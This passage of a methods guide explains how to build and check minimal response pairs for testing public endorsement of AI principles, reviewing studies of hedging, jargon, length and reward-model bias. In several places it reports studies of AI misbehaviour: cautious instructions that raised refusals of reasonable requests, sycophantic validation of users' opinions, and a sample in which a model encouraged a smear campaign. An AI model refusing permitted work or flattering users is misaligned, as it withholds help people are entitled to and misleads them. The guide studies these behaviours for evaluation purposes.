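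A hedge on a single claim can also have a large effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedges appeared only on an assistant's wrong answers. Acceptance of those answers fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of the unhedged correct answers barely changed. In another condition, the system chose when to hedge and sometimes hedged correct answers. Acceptance of those fell from 87 to 49 percent, although the study found no significant differences overall in that condition.

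When the clause says that the assistant should admit doubt, some of this effect is intended, because "probably" should make the reader less sure of the year. The off-target part is the impression that the assistant knows little about anything. The designer can limit it by attaching the doubt only to the doubtful claim and leaving the other sentences as firm as they are in the unhedged version. For example, if the user also asks what the bridge is made of, and the assistant has good evidence that it's steel, both answers should say so plainly.

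The evidence on technical language is more puzzling. In the 2023 experiment, complex wording slightly raised the quality ratings, but in the controlled pairs of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9 percent of the time. The complex answers of 2023 may have been better in substance, since the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in them, whereas GPT-4o's jargon rewrites started from an existing answer and mostly changed its vocabulary. In the existing preference data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none, which also suggests that jargon often comes with something else that people want. A response written to sound "professional" or "objective" may well contain technical terms, which a designer would have to replace with the words in the other version.

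Warmth raises the opposite problem from hedging, because a warm answer may flatter the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and had GPT-4o make one version of each answer more agreeable by validating the user's view and mirroring their language. Human judges chose the sycophantic version about half the time. An even split like this can result from judges having opposite preferences.

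The judges of the sycophancy pairs agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance, which suggests that neither version was clearly better. A pair scores 1 when all three judges chose the same answer and two-thirds when one dissented. Judges choosing at random would average 0.75, and the sycophancy pairs averaged 0.741. The length pairs averaged 0.719, so the preference for shorter answers also varied a good deal from judge to judge.

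These pairs can't show whether people like a warm tone, since the agreeable version may also have endorsed the user's opinion about modern art. A clause about kindness requires only a few words that show consideration, such as an acknowledgment that a decision is hard. It doesn't require taking the user's side, because a kind person can disagree. Similarly, the voters who asked for respect didn't ask for praise such as "Your insightful question."

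### Helpfulness

Caution often makes an answer less useful. Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious and uncertain in order to change their tone. The instruction didn't mention refusal, but the share of answers that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. Someone who uses a similar instruction to write the cautious response in each of 100 pairs might end up with 20 or more pairs that compare an answer with a refusal.

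In a separate part of the same study, crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 answers while others marked errors in them. Refusal lowered the overall score more than any other error did. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a refusal is easier to notice than a factual error, which a rater has to look up.

How the assistant refuses also matters. In the user study behind *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance, in which the assistant helps with some of the request, drew the mildest. The way the assistant responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged the replies to be, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1 percent. Raters asked to judge whether an assistant should refuse a harmful request may therefore be reacting mostly to how unpleasant the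 refusal is. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that when refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised people's average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but satisfaction with the whole set of answers stayed slightly below that of people who met no refusals.

An answer can also be unhelpful without refusing. The vagueness pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compare a response that briefly mentions many aspects of a topic with one that explains a single aspect in depth. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the two about the same length, so the vague answer has less depth but about as many words. A model that avoids committing to a position may drift into this style, and a designer who checks only for refusals and word counts won't catch it.

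Whether the loss of help is entailed depends on how the designer reads the clause. A missing date is entailed if the clause about confidence requires the assistant to withhold doubtful claims, but off-target if it only requires the assistant to admit doubt. The same question arises for the principle that favors the "least scary" response, as in the earlier example of the refused ghost story. An assistant can write a gentle ghost story, so comparing a frightening story with a refusal tests far more than the voters asked for. A fairer pair would have two complete stories, one frightening and one mild.

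Some clauses call for a refusal, as when a user asks for help with a burglary. The designer should write the refusal as a considerate assistant would, with a brief reason and any harmless help that the clause allows. A curt refusal would add rudeness to the comparison when the clause doesn't require it.

### Quality

A model told to break a rule can produce a caricature. It may insult the user if it is asked for a disrespectful answer, although most people who don't care about respect would expect only a brisk reply. A model told to give one side of the debate about closing the city center to cars may write, "Cars are ruining our city, and only a fool would defend them." A competent advocate would cite air quality and the experience of other cities. Raters who reject the caricature are rejecting bad writing, so the designer doesn't learn whether they want both sides.

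The Bradley–Terry formula shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose raters slightly prefer one-sided answers, so that when two responses are equally well written, the one-sided one scores 0.5 higher in liking. About 38 percent of raters would then choose the balanced answer. If the one-sided version is instead a caricature that loses 1.5 in liking for its poor writing, the balanced answer leads by 1.0 and about 73 percent choose it, which makes a minority preference for balance look like strong public support.

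Researchers don't seem to have measured how often language models write caricatures when asked to break a principle, but published instructions show how easily this can happen. Hosking and colleagues refined their instructions by trial and error to change the tone without making the answers too much worse, but their unassertive version still had to sound "unfamiliar with the topic", which describes an ignorant assistant rather than a modest one. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o not to overdo the sycophancy, but their example of a sycophantic answer calls it "truly amazing" how well exercise suits the user's health, which few people would mistake for ordinary friendliness.

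Asking raters to ignore the writing and judge only the behavior probably won't solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. The raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people's overall impression of an answer affects how they rate its individual qualities. If so, a badly written but respectful answer may lose even when raters are asked which answer is more respectful. Clearer instructions, examples and training might help to some extent.

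The response that follows the clause can also be the caricature. If it apologizes three times to be kind, even people who value kindness have a reason to reject it, and the designer may then wrongly conclude that the public doesn't support the clause it voted for.

Breaking the rule entails some loss of quality. A one-sided answer tells the reader less about the dispute, and a rater can reasonably prefer the balanced answer for that reason. Clumsy sentences, contradictions, spelling mistakes and weak arguments, however, are unrelated to the principle being tested. The designer can ask whether someone who disagrees with the endorsed statement would be content to receive the rule-breaking answer. If that person would be embarrassed by it, the answer doesn't represent the behavior that the voters were rejecting.

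### Where reward models and model judges depart from people

Having a language model rate the pairs is much cheaper than having people do it, but the model's choices can differ from theirs. On the controlled pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, models and people made conflicting choices in 39.4 percent of cases. The study's four reward models chose the lengthened answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They chose the vague answer in about 61 percent of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, picked the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people, while the reward models picked it less often than people did.

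Newer work suggests that the direction of a model's length bias is hard to predict. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier correct answer of about 480. An older model favored wordiness. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Padding or trimming responses to suit one model may therefore make the comparison worse for another.

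Ten of the twelve model judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favored the longer response more often than people did. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was negligible when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter, and it grew to 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long. Keeping the lengths similar would therefore remove much of this distortion. But a clause about presenting all sides entails a longer response, so similar lengths would also remove a difference that comes from following the clause. If the lengths are left different for that reason, a model judge would be a poor choice of rater.

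*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content. Expansion pairs compare an answer with a longer version that adds no new facts, and truncation pairs compare a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40 percent of its length. Three of the model judges leaned toward the expanded version, but they also chose the full answer over the cut one 88 to 100 percent of the time, so they were responding to content as well as filler. Designers could give both kinds of pairs to human raters before deciding how much to worry about length.

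Reward models also penalize hedges. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer, all five reward models scored it lower than the same answer without the phrase. The models' accuracy in picking out correct answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent when only the correct answer was hedged. Such a model would probably score the bare date higher in the bridge pair, whichever answer the public prefers.

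The errors are worst when style and preference conflict. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on human preference data in which the style of the responses conflicts with the choice that people made. The models agreed with people in only 20 to 51 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. Response pairs for an endorsed statement are meant to catch such cases, in which people choose a plainer answer because of what it does.

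Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by retraining them on edited pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the response people had rejected, and kept the other as the preferred one. After training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 percent of cases, down from 39.4 percent. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

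Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict with people fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. The 3.4-point drop for length is well within the margin of error. Conflict rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. These increases could also be due to chance, but the researchers' explanation is that the reward models already favored structure only as much as people did, and sycophancy less, and the new pairs pushed them further against both.

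No person had judged the added feature in the new pairs. The researchers had assumed that it was undesirable and labeled the pairs accordingly. A designer who makes pairs from an endorsed statement could repeat this mistake by labeling the response that follows the clause as preferred without showing the pair to anybody. A model trained on these labels would learn to favor whatever else the language model had put into that response, including its length and bullet points.

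## Ways of producing the two responses

The way a designer produces a pair largely determines how many off-target differences it has. Methods range from the loosest, in which a language model writes two separate answers that can differ in anything, to the tightest, in which a person changes one word of a finished answer. Tighter methods leave fewer off-target differences but take more work for each pair and depend more on the starting answer.

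### Two answers to one prompt

The simplest method is to send the same prompt to a language model twice. The model picks its words partly at random, so the two answers differ. *Constitutional AI* produced its pairs this way.

When both answers are sampled from the same model with the same prompt and instructions, they differ only by chance, so over many pairs neither side will be better written. But the two answers often barely differ in the target attribute. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) gives an example from LLaMA-7B, a small model made by Meta. A user who wants to ruin someone's reputation asks for help with a damaging claim, and both sampled answers help. A model that compared them for harmlessness still gave the second a 0.577 probability of being better, a more decisive label than most in that dataset. The label must have come mostly from something other than harm.

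Sampling works worst for behavior that models rarely show. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model classified 91.3 to 99.8 percent of their replies as comforting and supportive, compared with 46.2 percent of human replies. The researchers also gave a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, six attempts at each request. When the right reply was a constructive challenge, the model produced one in any of its six attempts only 7.9 percent of the time. A designer who wants to test whether an AI should challenge people could sample for a long time without getting a usable pair.

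The designer could instead sample dozens of answers and keep two that differ in the target, but those two will tend to differ in other ways too. Among answers about closing a city center to cars, for example, the ones that give both sides are also likely to be longer and have more headings.

### Opposite instructions

A designer can make the two responses differ more reliably on the target by giving the model opposite instructions. In the method that Yang and colleagues call contrastive distillation, the model answers two copies of a prompt. One copy has a short note asking for a harmless response, and the other has the same note with "harmful" in place of "harmless". The researchers record the answer to the first copy as preferred without asking anyone to compare the two.

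They set two conditions for the notes. One note must make the desired attribute more likely than the other does, and the notes should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the answers differ little in other ways. They think the second condition often deserves more attention.

Similar notes don't guarantee similar answers, however. With the note asking for a harmless response to the reputation prompt, the model warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences. With the other note, it urged the user on, admitted that there was "absolutely no justification for the claim" and joked that the internet never forgets. Only one word of the instructions changed, but the second answer is also flippant and much shorter. Raters would reject this kind of caricature for its silliness as well as its harm.

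Yang and colleagues wanted training data, for which a large contrast is useful. The preference models they trained on these pairs agreed with people more often than models trained on sampled pairs did, but not always by much. On human-labeled pairs about harmlessness, their models agreed with people 52.4 percent of the time when a 7-billion-parameter model had written the training pairs and 55.9 percent when a 30-billion-parameter model had. Guessing would give 50 percent. Labeling responses by the instruction that produced them is therefore a poor substitute for asking people which response they prefer.

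Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, usually adds a style instruction, such as "be concise", to the prompt for only one of the two responses. The other response comes from the same prompt without the instruction. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The styled response counts as preferred if the style is desirable, and the plain one does if it is undesirable. A third version contrasts a desired style with an undesired one. The example of an undesired style, "be verbose and rude", changes both length and manners, so a rater who rejected the response might be objecting to either.

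A plain response is a good baseline for testing a clause because it is close to what users already receive. The comparison fails if the plain response already shows the behavior, or if the model doesn't fully follow the instruction. Both problems arose when Butcher had a model summarize news articles. An instruction to include everyone's full name changed little, since the model already included names. An instruction to censor names only reduced the average from 4.37 names per summary to 1.25.

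Abstract instructions did worse. Butcher trained one model to prefer responses it had written under an instruction to be unbiased, ethical and fair. The model's score fell from 61.7 to 59.4 percent on a test of social bias, where a higher score means less bias, and from 81.8 to 61.4 percent on a test of common sense. Training another copy to reject deliberately biased responses raised the score on the social bias test to 66.9 percent. Butcher thinks the model had trouble following an instruction as abstract as "be unbiased".

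Many endorsed statements are just as abstract, so pasting one into the prompt does not reliably produce the behavior. An instruction that names the target attribute, such as "say that the date is uncertain", gives the model something specific to do. Even then, the model writes the two responses separately, so nothing ensures that they match in other respects. Reber and colleagues criticize Butcher's method for this reason, and the criticism applies equally to contrastive distillation.

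### Answers written from different viewpoints

OpenAI used a broader kind of variation for CoVal, the dataset from its collective alignment study. Hitzig and colleagues describe how the team wrote the prompts around 12 principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly disagree about, including "Express uncertainty" and "Be empathetic". For each prompt, the team had a model set out different views of the ideal answer, and then had a model write a response to suit each view. They picked four of these responses at random. (OpenAI's earlier account of the study mentions viewpoints for only three of the four.)

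The roughly 1,000 participants saw up to 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked the four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, with negative ratings for behavior the response should avoid. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After removing unclear or irrelevant material, the team had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

This method can reveal preferences that a designer wouldn't have thought to test, but it holds only the prompt fixed, so the two responses can differ on several criteria at once. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the U.S. economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments for and against, some history of the idea and a discussion of whether people would work less.

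To score a response, the team took each criterion it met and multiplied that criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They added up these products and divided by the highest possible total. They also made a shorter list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and scored each response by the share of those criteria it met.

To test whether the scores predict what people prefer, the team ran a validation study with 982 raters and 140 of the prompts. The raters included 685 participants from the original study and 297 new ones from 31 countries. For each prompt, the team took the response that participants had ranked highest and had a model rewrite it in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote the response up to three times, adding one more criterion each time. In the second, it made the same number of rewrites but aimed only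 at general helpfulness and clarity. Raters then ranked the original response and the two final rewrites.

The higher-scoring response won a little over 60 percent of the individual comparisons, among both returning and new raters. When the team combined the raters' rankings into one order for each prompt, the scores ordered about three-quarters of the pairs the same way.

The general rewrite controls for the effects of rewriting. Both rewrites come from the same response and go through the same number of rounds, so if raters like text that a model has revised several times, both should benefit. If raters still preferred the rewrite guided by the criteria, the criteria would be a plausible reason. But the published win rates pool all three comparisons, so they don't show how often the guided rewrite beat the general one.

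Even with that figure, the control couldn't separate the effect of one criterion from another's, because the guided rewrite may contain up to three new behaviors. The control also doesn't hold length fixed, since meeting more criteria usually takes more words. Hitzig and colleagues note that a response meeting every criterion on the full list could be too long. The general rewrite may also make the response much clearer, in which case raters may choose it for its clarity even though they like the criteria.

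A designer could adapt this study to test one clause by keeping the shared starting point and the equal number of rounds but adding only one criterion. For the control, the instruction would be to rewrite the response without changing its content or behavior, so that the control doesn't improve in some other way.

### A single rewrite

The designer can take one finished answer and have a model rewrite it, changing only the target attribute. Reber and colleagues give the example "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The original and the rewrite usually share their facts, their order and much of their wording.

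The instruction's wording determines what changes in the rewritten response. Reber and colleagues compare an instruction to make a response "more helpful" with one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer version is more precise, but it also requires extra content, so it defines a different attribute. They recommend reading a batch of rewrites, revising the instruction, and repeating until the target attribute changes as intended.

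Reading the rewrites is a good way to check the target, but it can miss small changes elsewhere. Reber and colleagues found signs of such changes when they had a model switch the sentiment of some responses and then switch it back. If only the sentiment had changed, a reward model's scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they didn't.

For clauses about confidence, it can also be unclear whether a rewrite changed only the tone. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a model was instructed to rewrite factual claims in several styles, one of them more cautious, while keeping their meaning. The people who checked the rewrites agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. This is understandable with hedges, because "probably" makes a claim weaker as well as gentler. The designer should decide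 in advance that the weaker claim is part of the target and that the date must stay the same.

The main weakness of a single rewrite is that all the accidental changes fall on one side of the pair. If the model also corrects spelling and smooths sentences when it rewrites, only the rewrite will have this polish. Raters who like polished writing will then seem to like the attribute.

### Rewriting the rewrite

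A model asked to change one attribute of a response may also change others, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. The model first switches the target attribute, then switches it back in a second rewrite. The designer sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites, so if the model corrects spelling every time, both versions will have correct spelling.

Their method is RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, and it estimates the average effect of an attribute on a reward model's score *R*. Let Re(*y*, 1) be what the model writes when told to give response *y* the attribute, and Re(*y*, 0) what it writes when told to take the attribute away. If the original response lacks the attribute, the estimate for that response is

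δ = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

and if the original has it, the estimate is

δ = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).

Both formulas compute δ by subtracting the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. The mean of δ over the whole dataset estimates the attribute's average effect. The mean over only the responses that began without the attribute estimates the effect of adding it to responses like those.

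The proof that errors cancel divides a response into three parts: the target attribute *w*, which is 1 or 0; the features *z* that rewriting never changes, such as the topic; and the features ξ that rewriting may change, such as spelling. The proof depends on two assumptions.

1. The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The model may correct all typos or only some, but it must be no more likely to correct them when it adds the attribute than when it removes it.
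2. The score is a sum, *R* = *f*(*w*, *z*) + *g*(ξ). Typos therefore lower the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute.

Take a response that lacks the attribute, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. The expected value of δ is then

E[δ] = *f*(1, *z*) − *f*(0, *z*) + E[*g*(ξ₁)] − E[*g*(ξ₂)].

Under the first assumption the last two terms are equal, so they cancel and leave only the effect of the attribute. If the designer compares the first rewrite with the original instead, the last term becomes *g*(ξ₀), where ξ₀ includes any typos in the original. The last two terms then cancel only if the original already reads like a rewrite.

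To test the method on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues used film reviews and the attribute "starts with a vowel", which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, so the harmless attribute occurred together with a harmful one. GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, corrected typos without being told to.

One review that began with "It" and was full of typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second began with "It" again, had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows an effect of zero.

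The same thing happened across the dataset. As the researchers added more typos, both a simple comparison of the original reviews and the single-rewrite method showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test used a classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative, a task for which length should be irrelevant. The researchers skewed the sample so that long reviews were more often positive. This changed the simple comparison's estimate a lot, the single rewrite's slightly, and RATE's barely at all. On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60, so cost isn't a serious obstacle.

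All of these tests used reward models or the classifier, so they don't show that errors cancel when people do the rating. Reber and colleagues say their proof only gives conditions under which the method works, and there are reasons to doubt that response pairs meet either one. A model told to add doubt may also recommend an expert, and when told to remove the doubt, it may leave the recommendation in or add a boast. These errors depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote twice to make pairs that differed in length, which people then rated, and the lengthened answers still had pompous vocabulary that the shortened ones lacked.

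Human raters may also violate the second assumption. Suppose the model adds a warm closing line to both rewrites. Raters may find it pleasant after a considerate answer but insincere after a brusque one, so it would help one response and hurt the other. Raters see both responses together, which makes such clashes easier to notice, whereas a reward model scores each response separately.

RATE's errors also cancel only on average. In any single pair, the model may correct a sentence in one rewrite and leave it clumsy in the other. This is acceptable for someone averaging thousands of scores, but a designer who plans to show raters 50 pairs still has to read each one.

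### Edits limited to marked passages

Telling the model where it may edit is a more direct way to limit accidental changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find out which behaviors a reward model favors. It starts with a pair in which the reward model scored one response higher and a short description of a behavior that might explain the gap, such as answering the question before giving any background.

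A language model looks at each response separately and copies out the exact phrases that show the behavior. If both responses show it, or if the case is unclear, the researchers drop that behavior for that pair. Otherwise, a model uses the phrases to locate its edits, removing or weakening the behavior in the higher-scoring response and adding or strengthening it in the lower-scoring one. The researchers instruct the model to preserve everything else, including errors, length and style, and to edit beyond the copied phrases only if the answer would otherwise be incoherent.

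On a sample of 50 response pairs, He and colleagues compared this method with random edits and with a plain instruction to add or remove the behavior. Two language models rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change while changing little else. The table gives the mean scores.

| Method | Adding: rated by GPT-5-mini | Adding: rated by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing: rated by GPT-5-mini | Removing: rated by GPT-4.1-mini |
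|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Plain instruction | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Marked passages | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

Marking the passages made little difference when the model was adding a behavior and more when it was removing one, probably because an addition can go into one sentence, while removal requires finding every place where the behavior occurs. The evidence is limited because GPT-5-mini had also written the edits and no people rated them. The marked-passage method also drops unclear cases, so its advantage may come partly from choosing easier edits.

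Examples published by He and colleagues show what can still go wrong. One prompt asks why waves are always on land, and the behavior to add is asking the user which kind of wave they mean. The original answer ended with an odd question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The edit replaced it with the clarifying question, which removed a flaw as well as adding the behavior. The reward model's score rose by about 2.5 points, and some of that increase may come from removing the flaw.

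Another prompt asks why cattle can fly. The edited response adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start and keeps the rest, including a clause that implies cattle have wings. Keeping the clause is correct if the aim is to change one thing, but it might distract raters in both versions. The designer should therefore choose a sound answer to edit.

The researchers also made very small edits to a one-sentence answer about a machine learning model's expected accuracy. To make it more assertive, they changed "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy." To express uncertainty, they kept the sentence and added that confidence in the estimate was roughly 80–90 percent. This edit also introduced a number the user hadn't supplied, so a rater might prefer it for being more precise. A hedge in a test pair should express doubt about a claim without adding a new claim.

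### Editing by hand

A human editor can change only the words that carry the target attribute, and can immediately see when an edit has introduced a new claim. Reber and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wrote alternative versions of restaurant reviews, for example changing whether the reviewer liked the ambiance, to measure how much each opinion affects a program's judgment of the whole review.

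Hand editing can also introduce unintended differences. In the experiment by Tierney and colleagues, people who reversed the humility of an argument while trying to keep everything else the same still changed how informative it seemed. An editor may hedge with the same phrase every time, or write the version they agree with more carefully. Using several editors, and not telling them which version the designer expects to win, would reduce both problems. So would having half of them start from an answer that shows the behavior and the other half from one that doesn't.

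The greater difficulty with hand editing is scale, since a person can't carefully edit thousands of answers. It still seems best for a few dozen pairs about one clause. For larger sets, a designer could have a model edit marked passages and then correct the results by hand.

### Pairs built to end in a tie

Developers also make pairs in which neither response should win. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs in Crome, a training method meant to stop reward models from favoring features such as length and formatting. To make its other pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a good answer, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewrite usually changes other features too, and developers don't have to list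 them.

For the tied pairs, the researchers take two answers and put them under an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so in their view neither deserves to win, although the two still differ in length, format and style. The label is a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model pays a training penalty of

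−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal. The model therefore learns to ignore whatever still separates the two answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried two ways to make ties by rewriting. In one, a model paraphrases an answer and the two versions are labeled as equal, but the paraphrase may accidentally change the content. In the other, a model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. The match is never exact, and training on the pair can't make the reward model ignore features that change along with the content, such as the extra length of a clearer explanation. Every kind of tie gave better results than training without ties. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, the general test of reward models, and ties made by matching content worked best on a test of reworded inputs.

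Unrelated questions need no further rewriting, but they wouldn't suit human raters judging an endorsed statement. An answer can be respectful or rude whatever the question was, so a rater could reasonably prefer the respectful one even if both are irrelevant. The tie label is also an assumption about what people would say. The paraphrase is a better model for a placebo pair, in which the target should be equal on both sides, provided somebody checks that the content and behavior haven't changed.

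Srivastava and colleagues also want the reward model to ignore length even when the longer response explains more clearly. A minimal pair, however, should keep any difference in length that the target attribute requires.

### A worked pair: "When was chess invented?"

This question can test the clause about confidence if the designer reads the clause as telling the assistant to say when it is unsure. Historians generally trace chess to chaturanga, an Indian board game usually dated to around the sixth century. No record of its invention survives, and some writers have argued for an earlier date or another country. The moves of the modern queen and bishop are better documented and date from late fifteenth-century Europe. The designer should confirm these points in a published history of chess before using the pair, because a mistake in either answer would give raters another reason to reject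 that answer.

Suppose the designer tells a model to give the date with complete confidence, then tells it to express uncertainty, and gets this first draft:

- **Flat:** "Chess was invented in India in the 6th century. There is no debate about this."
- **Marked:** "Great question! It's hard to say for sure, but chess may have emerged somewhere in Asia, possibly around the sixth century or even earlier. The queen and bishop seem to have got their modern moves in Europe in the late fifteenth century. I'd recommend asking a chess historian."

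The marked answer has 48 words and the flat one has 15, but this gap comes from the other differences between them, which the designer can correct one at a time.

1. **The flat answer makes a false claim about historians.** To state a date without a hedge is one thing, and to deny that anyone disagrees is another. Without its second sentence, the flat answer reads: "Chess was invented in India in the 6th century."

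2. **The marked answer praises the user and recommends an expert.** An assistant can admit doubt without doing either. Some voters may want assistants to point to other sources, but that is a separate clause. The designer deletes the first and last sentences of the marked answer.

3. **Only the marked answer mentions the queen and bishop.** A rater might choose it for the extra fact. The designer could delete the sentence, but copying it into the flat answer gives both answers a claim that needs no hedge, like the steel in the bridge example. The flat answer becomes: "Chess was invented in India in the 6th century. The queen and bishop got their modern moves in Europe in the late fifteenth century."

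4. **The marked answer also hedges claims that have good support.** "Seem to have got" becomes "got", and "somewhere in Asia" becomes "in India". The marked answer now reads: "It's hard to say for sure, but chess may have emerged in India, possibly around the sixth century or even earlier. The queen and bishop got their modern moves in Europe in the late fifteenth century."

5. **The two answers give different dates.** "Around the sixth century or even earlier" covers a longer period than "in the 6th century", so a rater who thinks that chess is older has a reason to choose the marked answer that has nothing to do with candor. Both should say "in the sixth century", spelled the same way.

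6. **The marked answer expresses doubt too many times.** "Hard to say for sure", "may" and "possibly" all qualify one short claim. A single "probably" is enough, and the first sentence becomes: "Chess probably emerged in India in the sixth century."

7. **"Probably" now covers the country as well as the date.** It also sits in a sentence worded differently from the flat one. If both answers mention the Indian game first and put the date at the end, the hedge can apply to the date alone.

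The finished pair is:

- **Flat:** "Chess began as an Indian game called chaturanga, in the sixth century. The queen and bishop got their modern moves in Europe in the late fifteenth century."
- **Marked:** "Chess began as an Indian game called chaturanga, probably in the sixth century. The queen and bishop got their modern moves in Europe in the late fifteenth century."

The two answers differ by one word. The designer could have produced the same pair by writing the unhedged answer first, marking the words "in the sixth century" and telling a model to express doubt only there. "Around" would have been the wrong word to add, because it makes the date less exact but doesn't indicate that it might be wrong.

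Some raters may want to know why the date is uncertain. The marked answer could add that no record of the invention survives, but then it would contain a fact that the flat answer lacks. Adding the same fact to the flat answer would imply doubt there too. An answer that explains the uncertainty therefore belongs in a separate pair, where raters compare it with the answer that uses only "probably".

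## Checking a pair and interpreting its ratings

The chess pair needed seven corrections, and all of them came from one careful reader. Designers know which difference they meant to create, so they easily overlook unintended ones. Other people should therefore check a pair before anyone rates it. How the designer asks for ratings also affects the answers.

### Blind checks before rating

Some judges should check the target attribute. They see the clause, the prompt, any background that raters will get (here, that historians are unsure of the date) and the two responses in random order. They say which response follows the clause better, or that the two are equal, without being told which one the designer expects to win.

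The choice should be obvious in a good pair. If 18 of 20 judges pick the hedged answer, they are very unlikely to be guessing, since 20 coin tosses produce 18 or more heads about twice in 10,000 attempts. Judges who think the assistant should withhold doubtful dates will say "equal", because both chess answers give the date. If a third of the judges say this, the designer should write a different pair or claim less for this one.

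Other judges should check everything else without seeing the clause. Each reads a single response and scores its tone, helpfulness and writing from 1 to 5. A program can count the words, headings and lists. The designer writes down beforehand any differences the clause entails, and the two versions should otherwise match.

Showing that two versions match takes many judges. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, 20 scores for each version give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.6 points on the gap between them. The edits for humility in the experiment by Tierney and colleagues lowered informativeness by 0.17 points. Twenty judges would probably miss a gap that small, so finding "no significant difference" among them is almost no evidence of a match. Bringing the margin down to 0.17 takes about 270 scores for each version. Few designers can collect that many scores for every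 pair, but 50 pairs with 20 scores per version give a margin of about 0.09 for the set as a whole. The designer should decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, and accept the set only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit.

Equal scores don't guarantee indifference either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people compared pairs of AI responses that already had separate helpfulness scores, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal scores.

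When two answers differ by a single word, as the chess answers do, any gap in helpfulness must come from that word. That gap is part of how people react to the attribute, so the designer can leave it alone. In longer responses, a gap is a reason to reread both versions and look for the cause.

Language models can do a cheap first round of checking, but their verdicts often depend on the order of the responses. The model judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested kept their verdict in only 64.8 percent of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two responses. The judges chose the first response in both orders in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and the second in 4.2 percent.

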